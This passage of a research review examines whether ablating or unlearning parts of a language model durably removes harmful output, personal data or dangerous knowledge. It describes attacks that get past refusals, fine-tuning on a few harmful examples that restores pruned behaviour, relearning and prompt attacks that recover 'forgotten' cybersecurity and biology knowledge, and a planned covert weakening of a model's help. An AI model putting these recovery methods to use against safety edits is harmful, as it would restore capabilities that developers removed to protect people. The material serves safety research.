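Anthropic also planned to use steering in a released product. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the announcement that steering, among other methods, would be used to limit Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. After heavy criticism, Anthropic replaced this within 48 hours with a visible switch to a less capable model. The plan would have weakened the model's help on certain requests without removing a disposition from the model itself.

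A developer's report, *Thomson* (2026), comes closer to permanent removal. It describes suppressing a misaligned behaviour with a small edit to the weights, a variant of directional ablation. For a weight matrix W and a direction v of length 1, the standard edit is

new W = W − λ v (vᵀW),

where λ sets the strength and λ = 1 removes the direction completely. The variant finds v in the usual way, by comparing average activations, but makes the correction along a different vector. It chooses that vector by estimating how sensitive the model is to changes in each direction, and it becomes the standard edit if the model is equally sensitive to all of them.

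The developers tried many combinations of direction, location and strength, and scored each edited model on approximate measures of misalignment and of changes in its other abilities. Such a search can select an edit that scores well on those measures by chance, much as Plunkett and Bandelow found a rare double dissociation by searching through thousands of lesions. A fair estimate of the remaining misalignment therefore requires prompts that were not used in the search.

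## Separating harmful output from other abilities

A developer can safely ablate a part of a model only if the model doesn't need that part for other work. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for the parts that produce answers to harmful requests, such as those for malware or hate speech. They set 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights to zero (roughly 40,000 to 230,000 weights, depending on the model), then measured the harmful answers and a wide range of other abilities.

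### Choosing the weights

Orgad and colleagues started with 412 harmful requests and an answer to each from a version of the same model that did not refuse. The loss L on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, so a high loss means that the model is unlikely to produce that answer. For each weight W, they calculated

score = W × (∂L/∂W),

averaged over the 412 answers. The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Zeroing the weight changes it by −W, so the loss changes by about minus the score. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, and zeroing it should raise the loss on harmful answers by about 0.1. Weights with the most negative scores do most to support harmful answers. Those with positive scores suppress them, so a method that ignored the sign would remove some weights that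 keep the model safe.

The researchers then scored the weights on 412 ordinary instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and left unchanged every weight that ranked high. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, they took the top 0.001% of weights for harmful answers, excluded any that were also in the top 0.01% for ordinary ones, and zeroed the remaining weights in that set all at once.

The score estimates what each weight does in the intact model, so backup weights that matter only after other weights are removed can score close to zero. Gong and colleagues proved this for gradient-based methods in general.

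### How far harmful output fell

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct models. A classifier rated each answer from 0 (a refusal or harmless answer) to 1 (a willing and specific harmful answer). Intact models refuse most harmful requests, so Orgad and colleagues used attacks that get past refusals. The table shows the ratings under their strongest combination of attacks.

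| Model | Intact, familiar requests | Pruned, familiar requests | Pruned, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.46 |

"Familiar" requests come from the same collection as the 412 used for scoring, but are not among those 412. For these, the table shows the best result among many settings that lowered accuracy on trivia questions by at most five percentage points. The new requests come from a separate collection, and their results use one fixed setting per model, so the gap between the last two columns has more than one cause. The new requests are closer to what a developer would face. The intact Llama model scored 0.67 on them, so pruning only about halved its harmful output.

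Under five other kinds of attack, harmful output fell by between 32% and more than 99%. One attack was tested at several strengths, and at an intermediate one the pruned Llama model scored 0.245, slightly worse than the intact model's 0.218.

The researchers also zeroed random weights, matched to the chosen ones in number, size and position among the model's matrices. This changed neither harmful output nor other abilities, so the effect depends on which weights are zeroed. But this control doesn't do everything Teuber wanted from a lesion of equal size, because most single weights hardly matter and zeroing a random set of the same size does much less damage overall. A stricter control would be to zero other weights whose loss harms ordinary abilities as much as losing the chosen ones does.

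A second control kept the chosen weights and zeroed the next ones on the list. Harmful output fell again, but by less, especially in the Qwen models and under the strongest attack. The chosen weights therefore matter most, but no sharp boundary separates them from the rest.

### Losses elsewhere

Pruning lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Scores on most other benchmarks also changed little. Instruction following dropped the most, partly because the pruned models had become too cautious.

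This caution was severe on subjects close to the harmful ones. Orgad and colleagues asked harmless questions about financial advice, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Pruning raised the Llama model's refusal rate on the harmless questions from 2% to 70%. After pruning, the two Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the smaller model apologised first in 73% of cases and the larger in 46%. Neither had apologised before. These changes did not show up on the standard benchmarks.

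Pruned models also refused to discuss harm. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 99% of the time, up from 1% before pruning. Once the researchers prevented these refusals, the models showed most, but not all, of their original ability to explain and recognise harm. Another model rated Qwen's explanations 3.9 out of 5, down from 5.0. Llama still recognised harmful requests, but it called 32% of harmless ones harmful, up from 2%.

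These results do not meet a strict reading of Li and colleagues' specificity condition, which requires that the model get no worse at anything else. The losses might be acceptable in a general chatbot, but probably not in a model that moderates content or answers questions about money.

Orgad and colleagues also chose weights using one kind of harm and tested the model on another, after removing any request that involved both. Zeroing weights chosen for malware, for instance, substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The same happened for almost every pair of categories. This helps a developer who wants to remove all harmful output, since the examples don't have to cover every kind of harm. It is a problem for a security company that wants to prevent hate speech but still needs its model to write malware for testing.

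It is less clear what the categories share. It may be something about harmful content, or whatever the model needs to comply with a request it has learned to refuse. The refusals of harmless financial questions suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right.

### Facts, alignment training and scale

This method does not isolate every ability it targets. When Orgad and colleagues applied it to factual knowledge, using 1,000 trivia questions, harmful output fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy in all three models.

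The comparison is a little unfair because a specific answer to a harmful request usually needs facts, while a trivia answer doesn't need any ability to cause harm. Damaging factual knowledge would therefore reduce harmful output even if the two relied on largely separate parts of the model. A better comparison would use another narrow ability that few others depend on. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities may also be separable.

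Separability, the degree to which a behaviour can be impaired without impairing others, also depends on training. The later stages, called alignment training, teach a model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. If trivia accuracy may fall by at most five points, pruning can cut the Llama model's harmful output by 92% after alignment training but only 48% before it. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, published versions from each stage, so the stages can be compared. The table shows the largest reduction in harmful output for a loss of at most ten points of trivia accuracy.

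| OLMo 3 version | Weaker attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| After initial pretraining | 47% | not tested |
| After further pretraining | 55% | not tested |
| After training on long texts | 78% | not tested |
| After training on example answers | 82% | 39% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 98% | 94% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After training on example answers, most of the apparent separability came from refusals, and it largely disappeared when the model could not refuse. A much larger change followed training on preferences, in which the model learns to favour one answer over another. Orgad and colleagues suggest that alignment training first teaches the model when to refuse and later makes harmful answers depend on fewer weights. They add that only a controlled experiment could separate the effects of alignment from those of more training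 in general. Their account fits the result for a version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions, but not explicitly for safety. Under the strongest attack, pruning reduced that model's harmful output by only 40% for the same loss of accuracy.

Pruning a few components to remove harmful output may work better on models that developers have already trained to be safe than on models without alignment training.

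Separability also depends on model size. Under the weaker attack, harmful output in Qwen2.5 models was inseparable from other abilities at 1.5 billion parameters, separable at 7 billion with considerable loss of those abilities, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion. Under the strongest attack on new requests, however, the 32-billion-parameter model kept far more harmful output than the 14-billion one (0.46 compared with 0.13). This may just reflect the settings chosen for each model, and Orgad and colleagues warn against reading much into such differences. Still, it is a reason not to extrapolate the trend to today's much larger models without testing them.

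### Few weights, many layers

Orgad and colleagues searched for a short run of consecutive layers in which zeroing the chosen weights would work as well as zeroing them everywhere. They found one for refusal in every model: five of 32 layers in Llama, six of 48 in the smaller Qwen and seven of 64 in the larger. For harmful output, no run of up to a quarter of the layers was enough. Half of the layers were enough in Llama, but not in either Qwen model.

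The search for refusal weights used an older method than the search for harmful-output weights, and it zeroed about 2,600 times as many. If those weights are spread evenly across layers, the short run of layers involved in refusal contains hundreds of times as many of them as the whole set for harmful output. In these experiments, refusal is therefore confined to fewer layers, but harmful output depends on far fewer weights.

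The search also allowed a comparison between the two halves of each model, again using ratings for new requests under the strongest attack.

| Model | All chosen weights zeroed | Only those in the first half | Only those in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

In Llama, the first half of the layers accounts for nearly the whole effect. In the smaller Qwen model, zeroing either half alone seems to do little, given that the intact model scored 0.64 on the familiar requests, but zeroing both nearly eliminates harmful output. This pattern would arise if the early and late weights were joined by OR, so that either set is enough to produce harmful output. It would also arise if the model can absorb a certain amount of damage before it fails. Someone who had tested the two halves only separately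 would have wrongly concluded that neither matters.

Whether weights scattered over many layers count as "localized" depends on the purpose of the term. Broca claimed that speech depends on a particular place in the brain, and by that standard harmful output in the Qwen models isn't localized. It also differs from maze-running in Lashley's rats, where the amount of damage mattered more than its location. In the Qwen models, zeroing an equal number of random weights had no effect. For removal, it is enough that the set of weights is small and known, because a developer can edit a scattered set as easily as a compact one.

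A list of 80,000 weights explains little about how the model works. Orgad and colleagues say that the weights are necessary for harmful output but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights collapses. Another risk is that the search might find a way to disrupt one behaviour even if no part of the model were dedicated to it, because it chooses from billions of weights the few that affect harmful answers most and ordinary ones least. The failure to separate factual knowledge is only weak evidence against this, for the reason given above.

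### Is refusing separate from answering?

Zeroing one set of weights impaired harmful output but not refusal, and zeroing another set did the reverse. Orgad and colleagues call this a double dissociation, a pattern neuropsychologists have used to argue for separate systems.

| Weights zeroed | Harm rating, Llama 8B | Refusals, Llama 8B | Harm rating, Qwen 14B | Refusals, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
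| None | 0.55 | 85% | 0.17 | 100% |
| Those for harmful output | 0.04 | 99% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Those for refusal | 0.73 | 6% | 0.78 | 4% |

The harm ratings in the first two rows come from the weaker attack, and those in the last row come from direct requests. All refusal rates are for direct requests.

Zeroing the refusal weights increased harmful output, and in Llama zeroing the weights for harmful output made refusals more common. Shallice's argument that opposite deficits rule out different amounts of damage to a single system depends on damage never improving performance, which isn't true here. A single mechanism that controls whether the model refuses or complies would give the same results if one ablation shifted it towards compliance and the other towards refusal.

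The way the researchers chose the weights makes this explanation more plausible. For the refusal row, they took the weights with the most positive scores on the harmful answers, so the two sets come from opposite ends of one list. Given their scores, the two sets should have opposite effects whether or not the model has two mechanisms.

The small overlap between the two sets is weak evidence that they belong to separate mechanisms, because different weights can belong to the same one. In Llama, the older and newer methods for removing refusal chose sets of weights that overlapped by only 0.02%, yet both methods remove refusal.

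When Orgad and colleagues disabled both refusals and harmful answers, the models often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of refusing or answering. This is the best evidence against a single control for both behaviours, because turning one control down and then up again should have produced a fluent answer or a refusal. The models had therefore lost something that harmful answers need, and removing the refusals didn't restore it. This result supports partly separate mechanisms, which the double dissociation alone would not.

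The evidence that harmful output can be separated from the ability to explain harm is weaker, and it differs between models. Llama showed only a single dissociation, since zeroing the weights for harmful output left explanations nearly intact, but zeroing the weights for explanation ruined both. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, zeroing the harmful-output weights damaged explanations about as much (a rating of 3.9) as zeroing the weights chosen for explanation (3.7).

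### Training after the ablation

The pruned models regained much, but not all, of their harmful output after fine-tuning on just 30 harmful requests with answers. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 10 for how useful they would be to a malicious user. After the same training, the intact models had a median rating of 9, and the pruned models' ratings tended to be lower. Some of the pruned models' answers had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer but no usable detail.

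The pruned models had therefore kept most of the necessary knowledge. They often failed to give a harmful answer even when they could not refuse, so they had lost more than a disposition to give one. But they still had the capability, because capability includes what a model can do after a little training.

Training on harmless instructions was less damaging, though not always safe. It raised the harm rating of the larger pruned Qwen model to 0.15, compared with 0.22 for the intact model after the same training. For Llama, the ratings were 0.04 for the pruned model and 0.30 for the intact one. A developer who plans to keep training a pruned model would have to retest it afterwards.

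Orgad and colleagues also used their method to prevent emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on bad medical, financial or sports advice, used its answers to score the weights, then zeroed the chosen weights in the original model. When they fine-tuned this pruned model on the same kind of advice, it gave fewer misaligned answers on other subjects. Pruning weights chosen for one kind of advice often worked for another, while pruning random weights had no such effect. Pruning weights chosen for harmful requests helped only occasionally, so the two problems seem to depend on largely different weights.

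The pruned models learned to give the bad advice as well as the intact models did, but in Nadaf's experiment, ablating directions throughout training blocked both the narrow behaviour and the broad one. Pruning was more specific in this respect, although the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model became significantly worse at writing code after it was pruned for sports advice.

### Do neurons have one job or many?

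Single weights are the smallest parts anyone can ablate. A neuron has thousands of them, so it can more easily serve several purposes, and for years most interpretability researchers thought that neurons usually do. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes neurons that respond to many seemingly unrelated things, as well as some that respond to only one. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents unrelated concepts with overlapping sets of neurons because it has more concepts than neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still think that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. If so, ablating a neuron to remove one behaviour will usually damage unrelated ones.

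*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this view rests on misread evidence. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many jobs that seem unrelated grew from one another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

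The 90% figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single job, as Cammarata acknowledges. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on such judgements because it traces how neurons affect the rest of the network. In a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the activations it studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But some neurons had several distinct roles. One neuron that mostly concerned Colorado had a rare second role concerning tornadoes, which a developer checking for side effects could easily miss.

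Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This explains part of the disagreement, because a neuron can respond to unrelated texts and still add the same thing each time. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the model is asked about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel.

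That neuron has one job by Shone and Dunlap's measure, but it contributes to two unrelated answers. Ablating it to make the model forget the password-cracking tool might also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel. The premise that a part does no other needed work is therefore stricter than the claim that a neuron has one job. To test the premise, a developer has to find out which behaviours depend on the neuron's output, which a short description of that output won't show.

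Even if individual neurons mostly represent separate concepts, directions in the residual stream may overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects the residual stream to represent extra concepts along directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. Ablating one such direction would slightly disturb the others, whereas ablating a neuron removes only what that neuron adds.

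Larger models also use more neurons at a time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these represent concepts related to the fact. Even if a developer can tell what each neuron contributes, they may therefore have to ablate many neurons, each of which the model may also need for other facts.

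## Removing knowledge, and whether it stays removed

Developers may want a model to forget particular knowledge, such as someone's address or how to write malware. Researchers call this unlearning. A developer can attempt it by ablation, but most methods train the model to stop giving the unwanted answers. Some of these methods first look for the parts of the model that process a fact and change only those, on the assumption that they are the best place to delete it.

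### Restoring an answer and removing it

A popular way to look for those parts is causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The experimenters add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about. They then run the model on the noisy input again, but replace one layer's output with its output from the clean run. The tracing effect of that layer is

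P(Seattle, with noise and the layer restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a layer's original output recovers much of that probability, that output carries information about the answer.

Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects in early to middle MLP layers. Their editing method, ROME, replaces a fact by changing one matrix in a single MLP layer. They edited layer 6 of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

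Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. For 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, they compared each layer's tracing effect with ROME's success in replacing the fact at that layer. The correlation was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

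These percentages are less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation to explain, and most of it was probably between the last layer and the others. Still, if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at one layer is no evidence that the model stores the fact there.

Replacing a fact is also different from deleting it, so Hase and colleagues tried other kinds of edit, including one that only lowers the probability of the right answer. Across four kinds of edit and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most 3.2 percentage points of additional variation. They reached the same conclusion when they repeated their original comparison but measured each layer's importance by setting its representations to zero, a form of ablation.

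One reason for the mismatch is that restoring a layer's output shows whether that output is enough to bring the answer back, but a developer who wants to delete the answer needs to know that nothing else can produce it. Another reason is that a layer's output depends on earlier layers as well as on its own weights. For example, layer 5 might look up "Seattle" and layer 15 might pass it on. Restoring layer 15's output would then bring the answer back, even though layer 15's weights hold nothing about Seattle.

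An edit can also work at a layer that plays no part in recalling the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override information that several other layers have built up. The model then gives a new answer, but the old information remains, and anyone who can undo the override can recover it.

### Which neurons, and which stage of recall

Tracing may find the wrong place, in which case a better method would help. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested this by deciding in advance where a model would store some knowledge. They trained a model on 90% of a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then taught it the other 10% while updating only a random tenth of the vectors that MLP neurons add to the residual stream.

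Finally, they made the model forget that 10% in two ways, once by changing only the vectors that held the knowledge and once by changing an equal number of vectors elsewhere.

Knowing the right place to intervene made no clear difference to unlearning. Lee and colleagues tried four unlearning methods on two models, with two measures of the trade-off between forgetting the chosen facts and keeping the rest. None of the 16 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. With one method on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the score was 0.619 in the right place and 0.625 elsewhere, where 1 would mean perfect forgetting with no loss of other knowledge. Five runs per comparison can't rule out a small advantage, but the results support their conclusion that no unique set of parameters has to change for a model to forget something.

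In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) studied facts about which sport an athlete plays and found that the location of an edit can matter a great deal. Earlier research suggested that models recall such facts in two stages. MLP layers look up the sport and add it to the residual stream at the athlete's name. Later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods that select components by their effect on the output, such as causal tracing, tend to pick out the extraction stage.

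To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, then chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose sharply. They then trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, changing the same number of weights for each selection method they compared.

Edits to the lookup layers carried over better to multiple-choice questions, on which the models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after edits elsewhere. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the forgotten information after edits to the lookup layers, compared with up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. After the causal-tracing edits, classifiers could still identify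 the true sport almost perfectly from the early layers, so those edits had mostly changed how the models used the fact.

The evidence from retraining comes from only one of their four editing tasks. In another, they changed the sport of every basketball player, so retraining on half of the players could simply teach the model to answer "basketball" for the rest. In the two tasks with more varied facts, retraining recovered almost nothing, no matter where the edit was made.

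Lee's and Guo's results are compatible because the two teams compared different things. Both of Lee's sets of vectors were spread randomly across all the MLP layers, so each set included vectors from whichever layers look up the facts. Guo and colleagues compared one stage of recall with another. They also found the largest benefits when they reworded the questions or retrained the model, while Lee and colleagues measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention without retraining. It may not matter which neurons a developer changes to stop a model from giving an answer, even if the stage of recall they target affects how easily the answer comes back.

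### Personal data in known weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also planted knowledge in known places, then tested whether it returned. They randomly picked 1,200 invented people from an existing collection, along with their email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details, and divided them into six groups. They then trained two open models further, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, letting each group's data change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups were to be forgotten and the other three kept.

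Boglioni and colleagues then applied three existing unlearning methods and checked which weights had changed. Their score is the probability that a random weight from the set holding the unwanted data changed more than a random weight outside it, so 0.5 means the method targeted the right weights no better than chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best method scored 0.515, even though they scored each method using whichever of several measures of change favoured it most. That method still suppressed the unwanted addresses almost as well as a method that was given the right weights and scored 0.915. This agrees with Lee's finding that a model can stop giving an answer without changes to the weights that store it.

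To see whether the data would come back, Boglioni and colleagues trained the models to answer questions about other invented people. They then asked for each forgotten detail 200 times and counted the people whose data leaked at least once. The method given the locations of the right weights leaked the fewest email addresses. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, the best existing method did as well, and another existing method leaked no phone numbers from the larger model.

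These results suggest that the choice of weights matters more for keeping data out than for suppressing it at first, but they don't establish this, because the method that targeted the right weights also used a different training objective from the others. The study didn't include the comparison that Lee and colleagues ran, in which the same objective is applied to an equal number of wrong weights. Both experiments also confined knowledge to chosen parameters, while ordinary training can spread it over the whole model. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data could confine it deliberately, so that they know what to remove later.

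### Deleted or only blocked

Deleting a fact and blocking its expression can produce identical answers to every test question. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference by what remains in the weights. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but imagine that it had been 1949 and that the model had learned that instead. If unlearning really deletes the answer, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The condition is then

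I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the quantity that Tononi and colleagues used to measure redundancy. If it is above zero, someone with the right method could use the weights to do better than guess.

Researchers can't calculate this directly for a large model, so they usually run a relearning test, in which they train the model a little more and see whether the knowledge returns. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, ran an early one on small models trained to find names in text. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters, they removed the half of the neurons most strongly associated with place names. The model's score for finding names, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two more passes through the training data, it was back at 0.915. The concept of a place name had shifted towards earlier layers, often to neurons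 that had previously responded to similar words.

This shows how quickly a damaged model can relearn a task, but not that its knowledge had survived, because the model could have learned the answers from the retraining data. Removing half of the neurons is also a very large ablation. In another model, DistilGPT2, removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons did more harm than removing those associated with place names, so the choice of neurons may explain little of the damage there.

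Deeb and Roger's test can distinguish new learning from the return of old knowledge. They take facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divide them into two sets, T and V. They try to make the model forget both sets, then retrain it on T and test it on V. Nothing in T reveals the answers in V, so if the model gets V right, those answers must have remained in the weights.

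In their main experiments, T had 628 facts and V had 157. They tested Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods. One trains the model away from the right answers, and another trains it on wrong ones. The third, called RMU, disrupts the model's activations on texts about the unwanted subject by pushing them towards a random vector. Deeb and Roger measured

recovery rate = accuracy on V after unlearning and retraining / accuracy on V after retraining the original model.

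For knowledge from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had done little harm to other knowledge. This exaggerates the recovery somewhat, because correct guesses count towards it, but most of the knowledge had clearly survived. If the original model scores 60% on questions with four options, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 53%, or 79% of the way from guessing to the original score.

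The results differed for random birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly before. The recovery rate was below 35%, close to guessing, with two of the three methods. They suspect that recently learned facts are easier to remove. If so, tests that plant new facts in a model, including those by Lee and Boglioni, may make unlearning look more durable than it is for older knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could find knowledge they had hidden themselves. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. The early layers still held those birthdays, but the model got only 35% of them right. Retraining on T raised its accuracy to 83%.

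A low recovery rate is weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than a high rate is that it remains. If a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on T may not uncover V. The test also doesn't suit capabilities such as programming, because they are hard to divide into independent parts. A developer who ablates components to remove such a capability can measure how fast it returns, but can't be sure how much of the recovery is new learning.

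### Learning after damage

Lo and colleagues call their models' recovery neuroplasticity, a term from brain research. The comparison fits better here than it did for self-repair, because the models keep learning after the damage, as Hong's mice did.

Deeb and Roger's reasoning also applies to patients. Suppose someone forgets a list of unrelated words after a stroke, practises half of them, and then recalls the other half too. Practice can't have taught them the words they didn't practise, so the stroke must have blocked access to those words without destroying the memory of them. A neurologist would also need to rule out spontaneous recovery, but this isn't a concern in a model because only the retraining changes its weights between the two tests.

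Training can also change which components a task depends on. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked these components in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B while training the models on tasks such as arithmetic and judging sentiment. The important attention components changed considerably, even on a task the model already did with over 85% accuracy, while the MLP components were more stable. A developer who keeps training an ablated model therefore can't rely on the original map of components, especially if the behaviour depends on attention heads. They think this also explains why finding the right location seems to help in many studies, because those studies mostly concern facts, which depend more on MLPs.

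### Removals that are harder to reverse

Retraining still defeats some widely used methods. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a modest amount of retraining raised an RMU-treated model's accuracy on questions about dangerous topics in biology and cybersecurity by 27 percentage points. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a few related examples could fully restore forgotten knowledge, while unrelated examples did not. Training on biology even helped restore knowledge of cybersecurity. Since biology texts are unlikely to teach a model much about hacking, this suggests that the unlearning had blocked both subjects in a similar way.

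Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) achieved much more durable results on Llama 3.1 8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They also used Deeb and Roger's design, retraining on 80% of the facts and testing on the other 20%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The new method is the best of their combinations on the first two subjects and close to the best on the third.

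| Subject | Original | RMU | RMU, retrained | New method | New method, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Dates of events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

On cybersecurity, retraining recovered about 90% of what the model had lost with RMU and 18% of what it had lost with the new method. The new method also did less damage to general knowledge. The model originally scored 65.1% on a general-knowledge test, and it scored 64.7% after the new method removed cybersecurity knowledge and 52.8% after RMU did.

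Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the directions along which a model's activations vary when it reads the unwanted texts. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and are common to many texts. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes activations along these shared directions, so retraining on some of the facts reverses the change for the others too. The new method removes the dominant directions from its training objective, so it changes activations along less common ones.

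In their simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that retraining reverses is about

1 − exp(−cσ²t),

where σ² is the variance along the direction, t the number of training steps and c a constant. Suppose retraining has reversed 90% of a change along one direction. Along another direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same training would have reversed only about 2%. In a check on this explanation, removing middle-ranking or random directions from the objective instead of the dominant ones left more knowledge for retraining to recover.

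This could be a problem for directional ablation, which finds a direction by averaging over many examples and so favours directions that the examples share. If Xiao's explanation also holds for ablation, a little training may reverse the removal of such a direction. These experiments did not test this, because they trained the weights and did not ablate anything.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, ablated (zeroed) weights whose inputs are much more active on the unwanted data than on other data. Training changes a weight in proportion to the activity of its input, so training on ordinary data hardly changes a weight whose input is inactive on that data. The protection against relearning is weaker if someone trains the model on some of the unwanted data, because that data makes the inputs active again.

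They tested this with facts about invented authors in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Their measure, extraction strength, is higher when the model needs less of an answer before it can complete the rest. They then retrained each model on a mix of forgotten and other facts. Extraction strength rose from 0.054 to 0.755 with RMU, but only from 0.093 to 0.195 with one version of the pruning method. In a model that had never learned the facts, it rose from 0.064 to 0.082.

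Pruning made the removal more durable, but it also weakened the model's other abilities. The pruned model scored 0.555 for general usefulness, compared with 0.658 for the model that had never learned the facts. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the strongest version of the method lowered accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 58% to 43%, and on general knowledge from 79% to 67%.

Such losses complicate any relearning test, because a badly damaged model may fail to relearn anything. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, some models seemed hard to retrain only because their general behaviour had already collapsed. A developer should therefore check that the model still performs other tasks well before treating slow relearning as a success. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that six methods tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable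 or to damage the model too much.

Whether a removal appears durable can depend on the test. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a model that had forgotten five topics answered only 9 of 60 questions about three of them after 1,000 steps of retraining on the other two. But in another of the paper's tests, relearning raised a measure of the forgotten knowledge to 58%.

Another way to leave hidden knowledge behind is to train a new model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applied ordinary unlearning to one model, then trained a second, randomly initialised model to imitate it. The second model relearned the removed material much more slowly than the first. This makes sense if unlearning had only blocked the knowledge in the first model, because the second learns from its outputs and inherits none of its weights. But the developer must pay to train another model, which removes much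 of the appeal of switching off a few components.

### When blocking is enough

A developer may not need to delete knowledge if users can't retrain the model. When a company keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning, outsiders can't carry out the attacks described above, so the block only has to withstand prompts. Deeb and Roger say that safety may not require complete deletion.

It is hard to show that no prompt gets past the block. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* reports that emphasising keywords could revive supposedly forgotten knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that RMU withstood many automated attacks, but that people later recovered dangerous information with attacks they wrote by hand. They prefer deletion partly because no prompt can bring out information that is gone, so developers don't have to anticipate every prompt.

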